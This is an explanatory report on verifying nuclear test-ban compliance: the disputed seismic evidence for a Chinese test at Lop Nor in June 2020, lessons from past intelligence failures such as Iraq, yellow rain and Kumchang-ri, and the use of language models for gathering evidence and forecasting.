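In the dispute over 22 June 2020, the United States accused China before any evidence was public. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese army had hidden the tests because it knew they broke China's commitments. According to DiNanno, it had used "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The speech, which the US delegation circulated in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), contained no seismic data and no confidence level.

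Earlier American statements had been more cautious. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), an August 2019 State Department report judged that China had probably carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018 but did not conclude that it had broken the test ban. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) notes that the April 2025 compliance report, published almost five years after the alleged explosion, did not mention Chinese testing of this kind. Washington has not publicly explained what changed. Lori Dengler, in a column for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guesses that AI is one reason the tremor attracted attention again. This is possible but unconfirmed, since software can search old recordings with little effort.

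Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, Christopher Yeaw gave a talk in Washington in which he cited the magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at Kazakhstan's Makanchi station. He declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence besides the seismic readings (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). His wording was slightly softer in Geneva on 23 February, when he called the tremor a "probable explosion". Six days earlier, he had said there was very little possibility that it was anything else (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

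The CTBTO also changed its account. On 6 February it reported no event consistent with a test, but on 17 February it reported two very small events of unknown cause. Osugi (2026) remarks in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the reason for the change is unclear. The Centre's rules may explain part of it. Its standard bulletin omits events that too few stations recorded, and Kitov found only one entry for the region on the day of the disputed signals, a magnitude 3.87 tremor 80 minutes after them. Staff who searched the bulletin would not have found the signals, but once they had an exact time they could look at Makanchi's recording.

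In the 11 days between the two statements, China cited the first in its defence. A Chinese Foreign Ministry report quoted its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, arguing on 11 February that the CTBTO's failure to detect a test fully demonstrated that the American charge was groundless. That failure did not disprove the charge, because a small test could fall below the network's detection threshold. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China's denials have not addressed the two events that the CTBTO later described.

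### What the recording contains

The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi places both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A location from one station is very uncertain, so this distance is only weak evidence in China's favour. NORSAR, which found a signal in the same minute, warned that it could not locate the epicentre precisely. The source might be at the test site or far outside it.

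The 12-second gap between the two signals is ambiguous for the same reason. In August 2026 SWP suggested that a nuclear explosion caused the first signal and the collapse of its cavity caused the second. This is possible only if both signals came from the same place. If the published coordinates are even roughly right, they did not. If the coordinates are too uncertain to rule out a shared location, they are also too uncertain to support SWP's statement that the epicentre lay beneath the test site. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) adds that pairs of ordinary earthquakes can look similar.

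The best evidence for an explosion is the ratio of P waves to S waves. NORSAR found strong P waves relative to the S waves, which fits an explosion, as its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR. But a small earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, because S waves are weaker in some directions from the fault than in others. Dando thought a natural event was still possible, and NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

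NORSAR estimates a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if the source was an explosion in close contact with the rock. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tonnes to the State Department. The formulas for Shagan River and Nevada give about 5 and 16 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, although seismologists derived them from much larger explosions. These figures agree quite well, but they assume that the event was an explosion. Even if it was, it need not have been nuclear, because a mining company could also set off 10 tonnes of explosives.

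The event could have been a weapon test of significant size only if the explosion took place in a cavity, which would have weakened the seismic signal. The size of the reduction depends on the cavity's shape and the rock. The table uses reductions from Kitov for elongated cavities and, for the other two kinds, reductions from a 2012 US National Academies report quoted by Liang.

| Assumed setting | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield implied by a signal of 3–15 tonnes |
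|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Best result on record, in a salt dome | 70 times | 210–1,050 tonnes |

Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor well suited to decoupling because it is a salt lake. Liang points out that China's declared tests there took place in granite and other rock, which would make the middle rows more likely to apply. The seismic record does not show which row applies or whether there was a cavity.

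SWP multiplies the 10-tonne figure by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes. It argues that so large a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the only reason to multiply by 20 or more is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. SWP's statement that the available evidence is inconclusive is better supported.

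The next table separates the public case into its parts.

| Statement | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Makanchi recorded two weak signals at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart | Measurement | A recording that member states can check |
| The magnitude was 2.75 | Measurement, with a standard correction for distance | The strength of the waves at the station |
| The signals came from the test site | Inference | Direction and timing at one station |
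| The source was an explosion | Inference | The ratio of P to S at one station |
| The explosion was nuclear | Inference | No published evidence |
| The yield was 200 to 400 tonnes | Calculation from an assumption | A cavity that nobody has shown to exist |
| China concealed the test because it knew it was breaking a commitment | Judgement of motive | No published evidence |

### Looking for other evidence

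Kitov reanalysed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method. Unlike the Centre's standard software, Kitov's program looks for close matches between the recordings and the waveforms of 76 earlier events in the region. This can reveal signals too weak to stand out from the background noise, and Kitov estimates that it lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten. The program produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, in an area of about 780 by 750 kilometres. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test.

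This is weak evidence against the American charge. Kitov knew the date from the news but not the time, 09:18, so the study did not examine that minute in particular. The method also works best when an earlier event occurred within a few kilometres of the new one, which might not be the case for an explosion in a new tunnel. Analysts had also not checked the 30 events.

Kitov's results are more useful as a base rate. Twenty of the 30 events fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, and Kitov thinks this pattern points to open-pit mining and other industry. The disputed signals came during the same hours, when the program detected a small event somewhere in the region about every 80 minutes. But they originated some distance from the two busiest clusters, which makes a routine mine blast a little less likely.

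How much the tremor adds to the American case therefore depends on how analysts came to look at it, which Washington has not said. A weak signal from roughly the right direction would be impressive if a separate source had already told them that China would test that afternoon. It would be less so if they had searched years of recordings for small events near Lop Nor that resembled explosions, because such a search was likely to find one sooner or later.

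Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call the result inconclusive because the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave no sign visible in the images. Later images show new drilling and tunnels at Lop Nor, which may mean that China is preparing for future tests, but they are not evidence of an explosion in 2020.

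Better evidence may well exist. *Science* lists pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations between weapon scientists, and air samples from the US Air Force's Constant Phoenix aircraft. It also quotes Richards, who compared the Novaya Zemlya recordings in 1997 and believes that data from the China Earthquake Administration's dense network, which outsiders can rarely use, could settle the matter. Stations close to the source would improve the location and show whether the S waves were weak in all directions. China could release the recordings without admitting anyone to the test site, and they would be difficult to forge because they would have to match what Makanchi recorded.

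Neither government has published more. On 9 March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small nuclear tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. This shows that the belief extends beyond the State Department, but not what evidence supports it.

On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment*, Reuters). Such experiments help, but analysts will have to adjust the results for the rock at Lop Nor, much as they had to adjust the Nevada formula for Kazakhstan.

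According to SWP, the American moratorium on testing still contains a clause that would let the United States resume tests if another state does. President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, three months before DiNanno accused China, and DiNanno cited the Chinese and Russian tests as the reason for that order. This gives other governments a reason to ask for the evidence, though it does not make the charge false. Yeaw acknowledged in Geneva that some of them might not trust an American assessment.

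### What an inspection could settle

If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, the United States could first ask China for clarification. Osugi thinks that such a request, along with voluntary notice of large chemical blasts, might have prevented the suspicion. Voluntary notice would probably not have helped here, because it covers explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a chemical blast that produced these signals would have been far smaller.

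An on-site inspection could determine whether an explosion was nuclear, which seismology cannot. *Science* describes instruments that detect changes in gravity and the ground's electrical resistance, which may reveal a cavity or shattered rock, and arrays of seismometers that can map underground voids. A cavity would show that somebody had dug there, but proof of a nuclear explosion would have to come from its radioactive products. Inspectors would look for gases such as xenon-133 and argon-37 seeping from the ground. Kitov considers such leaks hard to prevent in fractured rock. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from June 2020, which counts somewhat against a test, though an explosion of a few tonnes would have produced little.

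Inspectors would have to arrive soon after a test to detect its radioactive gases. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days and half of any argon-37 in 35 days, so no measurable amount of either would remain from 2020. Longer-lived products such as caesium-137 would still be in the rock, but inspectors would have to drill in the right place to reach them and then show that they did not come from one of China's 45 declared tests.

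Choosing the right place would be difficult even for a prompt inspection. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and does not allow it to extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's two points are 59 kilometres apart, so no single inspection could cover both, and the test site is even farther away. Washington would have to choose between the CTBTO's coordinates and the tunnels at the test site. Radioactive debris of the right age would establish that China had tested. If the inspectors found nothing, they would have cleared only the area they had searched.

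## Weighing mixed evidence into an assessment: Iraq, yellow rain and North Korea

The public case about Lop Nor rests mostly on the record of one seismic station, but suspicion that a state has a hidden weapons programme usually comes from a mixture of purchase records, defectors' accounts, satellite images and laboratory samples. Bayes' rule applies to such a mixture in principle, but nobody can measure a defector's false alarm rate. Analysts therefore have to judge how much weight to give each item and which explanation fits the evidence best.

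### Comparing explanations

Each kind of evidence can mislead in its own way. A satellite image shows a building but seldom what people do inside it. A human source may know what those people intend, but may also be lying or repeating gossip. A document may be a forgery. A laboratory can measure a poison on a leaf precisely, but the result means little unless investigators know where the leaf came from and how much of the poison occurs there naturally.

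An item of evidence helps to decide between explanations only if it is more probable under one than another, so a denial that a government would issue whether or not it had broken the treaty is almost worthless. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, turned this idea into a procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every item of evidence, marks in a table whether each item fits each explanation, and then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, because much of the evidence for one explanation will fit the others too. Finally, the analyst checks which few items the conclusion depends on and notes what new evidence would change that conclusion.

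### Words for likelihood and confidence

ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, requires them to express likelihood in a fixed vocabulary. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, sets out the vocabulary.

| Wording | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
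| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under ICD 203, the analysts in the invented Calder case would write that the tremor was "almost certainly" an explosion (above 95 per cent) and that the explosion was "likely" to be nuclear (about 70 per cent). The directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they would have to give their confidence levels separately. A minister who read "we have low confidence that the explosion was probably nuclear" could not tell whether the analysts doubted the event or their evidence.

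ICD 203 has no matching scale for confidence. It mentions the quantity and quality of sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but does not define high, moderate or low. In a 2019 paper, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that agencies used different criteria and that most assessments seemed to default to "moderate". They also showed that likelihood and confidence are not fully separate. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but cannot sensibly call the invasion almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

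Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. A reader who sees the word "likely" therefore has some reason to ask the author for a number.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s uncovering and dismantling Iraq's weapons programmes, and left in December 1998 after Iraq stopped them from working. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment. They prepared it in about three weeks, instead of the usual few months, because senators wanted it quickly. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, a search team called the Iraq Survey Group concluded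 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War.

People, not software, made the errors behind the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) blamed analysts, the officers who gathered the intelligence, and their managers. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

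The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, 81 millimetres across and made of a high-strength alloy. The CIA thought that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Department of Energy, which has the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The next table applies Heuer's method to evidence from the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*.

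| Evidence available in 2002 | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| They had the same alloy and dimensions as tubes in rockets Iraq already made | A remarkable coincidence | Expected |
| Iraq wanted enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, when 10,000 to 14,000 could supply a bomb a year | Hard to explain | Easy to explain, since armies use up rockets |
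| Iraq asked for a more exact finish than rockets seemed to need | Partly fits, but centrifuges need a still more exact one | Fits if the engineers were overcautious |
| The tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge | Expected | Possible |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Expected, as a cover story | Expected |

Only the top two rows clearly distinguish between the explanations, and both favour rockets. The CIA put most weight on the fourth row. It told policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' purpose but all accepted that a centrifuge *could* use them. Many analysts came to treat this as evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme.

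The Department of Energy had published the dimensions of Iraq's rocket tubes in August 2001. A year later the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, still judged it highly unlikely that the disputed tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known the published dimensions. The CIA nevertheless took the Center's opinion as support for its own. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

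The agencies' agreement was also weaker than it looked. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy rejected the view that the tubes were for centrifuges but still accepted the judgement, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached the judgement without the tubes, so each of these two agencies thought the other's main reason for it was inadequate. A Department of Energy analyst later admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

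### One source on mobile laboratories

The agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in laboratories mounted on lorries. Almost all of the intelligence on these laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but refused to let American officers do so. It passed the results to the Pentagon's human intelligence branch, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch did not try to check Curveball's honesty because it thought this was the analysts' job.

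Analysts believed Curveball because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. This was weak support, since a chemical engineer could describe a workable mobile laboratory without having seen one. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the lorries used. The analysts set this aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

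Three other people had each supplied one report that seemed to confirm the story. One of these sources came through an Iraqi exile group, and in May 2002 the Pentagon branch announced that this source was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw the report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another of the three took back the story in October 2003.

In December 2002 a CIA officer from the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service argued at a meeting that nobody had checked Curveball properly. The CIA's biological weapons analyst disagreed and won the argument. Witnesses gave the commission conflicting accounts of how far up the agency the doubts went, but the doubts did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who described the alleged mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. The Iraq Survey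 Group found no mobile laboratories and concluded that two suspicious trailers captured in 2003 were for producing hydrogen.

### The Niger documents and the inspectors

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what appeared to be documents from the deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that the documents might be fakes, but CIA analysts waited months to ask for copies and kept answering questions about the uranium without mentioning the doubts. On 28 January 2003 President Bush said in the State of the Union address that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

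When the IAEA received copies, its staff recognised the forgery at once. They found forged signatures, wrong official titles and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A forger using a language model today would be less likely to make such mistakes, so checking where a document came from now matters more than checking its contents.

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. They visited a vaccine institute that the estimate had named as a possible germ weapons plant and found no sign of weapons work. The IAEA examined the tubes and found everything it saw consistent with Iraq's explanation. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, American analysts attributed the findings at the institute to the inspectors' inexperience, and the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the IAEA. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security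 Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

Iraq still could not account for all its old chemical and biological weapons, so the inspectors had not cleared it of everything. But a thorough search that finds no weapons should lower the odds that they are there. If analysts would have treated a discovery as proof of weapons and treated an empty site as proof that the weapons were well hidden, inspections could not change their minds.

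### What the inquiries found

Neither inquiry blamed the analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and hidden a nuclear programme. The WMD Commission criticised them for letting this reasonable starting point harden into a presumption, so that they required proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The senators called the result "group think" and found that nobody had used the agencies' formal procedures for challenging assumptions.

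Both inquiries also criticised "layering", which means building one judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons began with a type of tanker lorry that analysts associated with such weapons. Satellite images showed these lorries at ammunition depots in the spring of 2002, so analysts inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. From this they inferred that Iraq had resumed production and enlarged its stockpile, perhaps to 500 tonnes.

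If each of these three steps was 70 per cent likely, given the one before, each would count as "likely" under ICD 203. But the probability that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, which counts as "unlikely". Iraq could still have enlarged its stockpile even if the lorries were harmless, but the analysts would have needed other evidence to conclude that.

The number of satellite images of suspected weapons sites in Iraq more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and analysts who did not know this mistook some of the extra lorries they saw for increased activity. One senior analyst told the commission that chemical weapons specialists had been coming to believe that Iraq had few chemical weapons left. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a state hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

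The estimate contained caveats, but they were easy to miss. Its drafters stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about it than they had before the 1991 war. They also acknowledged seeing only part of Iraq's weapons work, but implied that the unseen part was even larger and did not consider that it might not exist.

Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. That finding is limited because the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treated the sudden shift from earlier assessments as suggesting but not proving undue influence. Analysts told the commission that the approaching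 war had led them to assume the worst, but they did not explain this to the estimate's readers.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxin weapons in Laos and Cambodia. The alleged victims were mostly Hmong villagers, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, and Khmer Rouge soldiers. The alleged poisons were trichothecenes, which are toxins that moulds produce. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson point out that both the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention covered these toxins, so Haig was alleging treaty violations as well as cruelty.

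*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that American officials listed some 400 attacks. The evidence came from refugees' accounts, yellow spots on leaves and stones that the refugees handed in, and laboratory tests. No Western observer had seen an attack. In July 1981 an army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled trichothecene poisoning. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then found three trichothecenes in samples from one alleged attack site. According to the magazine *Fungi*, the mixture was not known to occur in nature.

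Other laboratories could not confirm the result. The US Army's own chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples and found no trichothecenes, and British government chemists found none in their samples. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found no significantly higher toxin levels on leaves with yellow spots than on other plants in the region.

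In January 1982 a British scientist looked at a yellow spot under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. All the other samples that laboratories examined, at least 100, were also mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, which would be very odd for a manufactured weapon. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after a honeybee has digested it.

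Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild bees in Thailand, identified the spots as bee droppings. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague stood under a swarm near Chiang Mai that flew too high to see easily and covered an acre or more with yellow spots. A US government team saw similar showers a month later. Scientists in China had already described such showers in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province feared that aircraft were spraying poison.

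Chester Mirocha, who ran the Minnesota tests, told The Harvard Crimson (*Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*) that the bees were irrelevant because the leaves where the toxins were found had no yellow spots. The bee explanation does not account for his results. But American officials had described the yellow material itself as the weapon, and once it turned out to be bee droppings, they had no other substance to show. Meselson and Robinson attribute the reported illnesses to disease, explosives, smoke and riot-control agents.

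The dispute continues. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer weighed a large body of declassified records and concluded that the evidence strongly supported some use of chemical or biological weapons, though it did not allow a definitive judgement. The US government never withdrew the charge, and many Hmong survivors still say they were attacked. The evidence for a trichothecene weapon is very weak, but it is harder to rule out that some refugees were victims of other chemicals, because nobody took reliable samples at the time.

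### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that could have supplied plutonium for bombs. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that satellite images showed thousands of labourers digging a large underground site at Kumchang-ri. Officials suspected it would house a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed to one after the United States promised food aid.

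American inspectors visited Kumchang-ri in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor an extraction plant and was badly suited to both. A second visit a year later found no change. The images had been accurate, but North Korea puts much of its military underground, so a huge excavation there was weaker evidence of a nuclear plant than it would have been in most countries. The inspection did not clear North Korea as a whole. At about the same time, North Korea was secretly buying uranium enrichment technology, which was separate from the suspicion about Kumchang-ri.

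### Two programmes that analysts missed

American analysts overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 partly because they had underestimated them before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no organised programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb. The agencies had also guessed that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq eventually admitted to more than 30,000 litres, some of it already in bombs and missile warheads. According to the WMD Commission, analysts in 2002 worried about another surprise like that of 1991.

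In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States correctly suspected a leak from a military laboratory and said so publicly in 1980, but could not prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send. Meselson, whose doubts about yellow rain proved well founded, was among the Western scientists who found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s.

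In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson led a team to investigate. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, whereas a leak would have affected those downwind. The team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that nearly all of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Soviet doctors could have mapped the cases within weeks, but the authorities had seized the hospital records. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built a secret biological weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people, and Western agencies understood its size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

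### Trials of structured methods

Heuer's procedure is meant to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but the few experiments that have tested it give it little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that it reduced the bias only in people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018 David Mandel and two colleagues published a test on 50 intelligence analysts. Half had just learned the procedure and used it to estimate probabilities, while the rest worked as they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its estimates were slightly less accurate. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence that the procedure reduced bias.

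A simple statistical correction worked better in the 2018 test. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, so it would have done much less in 2002, when most analysts made the same assumption about Iraq.

These were short exercises with small groups and known answers, so they do not show how the method performs over months of work on a real programme. A table of evidence also lets a critic see why an analyst rejected an explanation, a benefit that none of these experiments measured. But a table can include only what analysts have looked up, and those at the National Ground Intelligence Center had not looked up the rocket.

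Another approach is to have a separate group argue the opposite case. The WMD Commission recommended this but thought it insufficient. It warned that such groups must not argue only for a harder line, as one did in the 1970s when it reviewed estimates of Soviet power. The commission also wanted analysts to test each piece of evidence against other explanations as it arrived, before they had formed a position.

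### What to look for in a draft

A reviewer cannot repeat months of analysis but can look for signs that something went wrong. The examples in the table come from the American assessments of Iraq.

| Sign in the draft | Example | What to ask the author |
|---|---|---|
| A firmer verb than in the last assessment | Iraq "could have" biological weapons became Iraq "has" them | What new evidence explains the change? |
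| Agreement among allies | Foreign services had shared reports without naming the sources | Did they all rely on the same person? |
| Vague praise for a source | "Credible" meant only that Curveball's account was technically plausible | Who has met the source, and what have they checked? |
| "Most agencies believe" | The nuclear experts' dissent on the tubes counted as one vote among many | Which agency knows most about this question? |
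| An innocent act presented as suspicious | Iraq bought ordinary goods through front companies too | How often does the state do this for harmless reasons? |
| Deception as the reason for missing evidence | Analysts said that fruitless searches showed how well Iraq had hidden its laboratories | What would the evidence look like if there were nothing to hide? |
| A title stronger than the text | Headlines in the president's daily briefing | Would someone who read only the title be misled? |

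A draft that clears a state needs the same scrutiny. "We have seen no sign of a programme" is reassuring only if its author can explain where people looked and how likely they would have been to see one. A reviewer of the November 1990 judgement on Iraq could have asked whether the agencies would have detected an organised programme if there had been one.

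## Using language models to gather evidence and draft

A language model may now write the first draft of an assessment. With access to the right files, it can translate documents, search an archive, compare a state's declarations with public records and write several fluent pages with references in less time than an analyst needs to read the declarations. These drafts can contain kinds of errors that nobody had to look for in 2002, such as citations of reports that do not exist.

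### What the systems can do

Language models save time on translation. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching the web, and choose its next step. The forecaster estimates that such software does in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. It cannot read every web page, and it sometimes misses connections that another forecaster would make.

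A language model is not trained on an inspectorate's own archive, so search software first finds the passages relevant to a question. The model then writes an answer from those passages and cites each document. The IAEA's 2025 workshop report compares this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, with retraining a model on an organisation's files, which costs more and needs regular updates. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*, the agency has signed an agreement with Atomic Canyon, which trained its search software on millions of pages from the US nuclear regulator.

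Software can link people and places in a knowledge graph, a network that joins names by relations such as "owns" or "works at". An analyst can then ask which suppliers a university shares with a metal workshop. The links fail if two places or companies have the same name. A team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested how well language models extract locations from public text for safeguards work. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* lists ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation among the obstacles. The team added authoritative map data to make the results more reliable.

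A country evaluation combines what a state has declared, what inspectors have found and what other sources show. A model can list mismatches between these, such as a laboratory that publishes on plutonium chemistry but appears in no declaration. It can then write a first draft of the evaluation, or make the best case against the analyst's draft. The IAEA describes a smaller role for AI. According to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that AI helps to filter and order sources, and denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform".

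The most capable systems run a whole inquiry. One model, the orchestrator, divides the question among others, which search, summarise what they find and return notes for the final report. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 reports from nine such systems on 40 tasks. Systems given the same question can return different evidence and reach different conclusions, so an analyst who reads one report sees only one of several possible answers.

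### Forecasting against skilled people

Analysts also need to know how far to trust a model's probabilities. One test is to ask it about events that have not happened yet and compare its forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

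In October 2025 the best model on the forecasting test ForecastBench scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

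Cassi's system searches for current news and combines several models. Language models used without these steps do worse. Tim Harford's column in *Al Bayan* reports scores, on an index where higher is better, of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for the general public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. An analyst who types a question into a general chatbot should expect a result closer to that of the ordinary models.

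In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, within the margin of error, compared with 20 points behind in the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the platform's seasonal cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that its forecasts extend only four months ahead.

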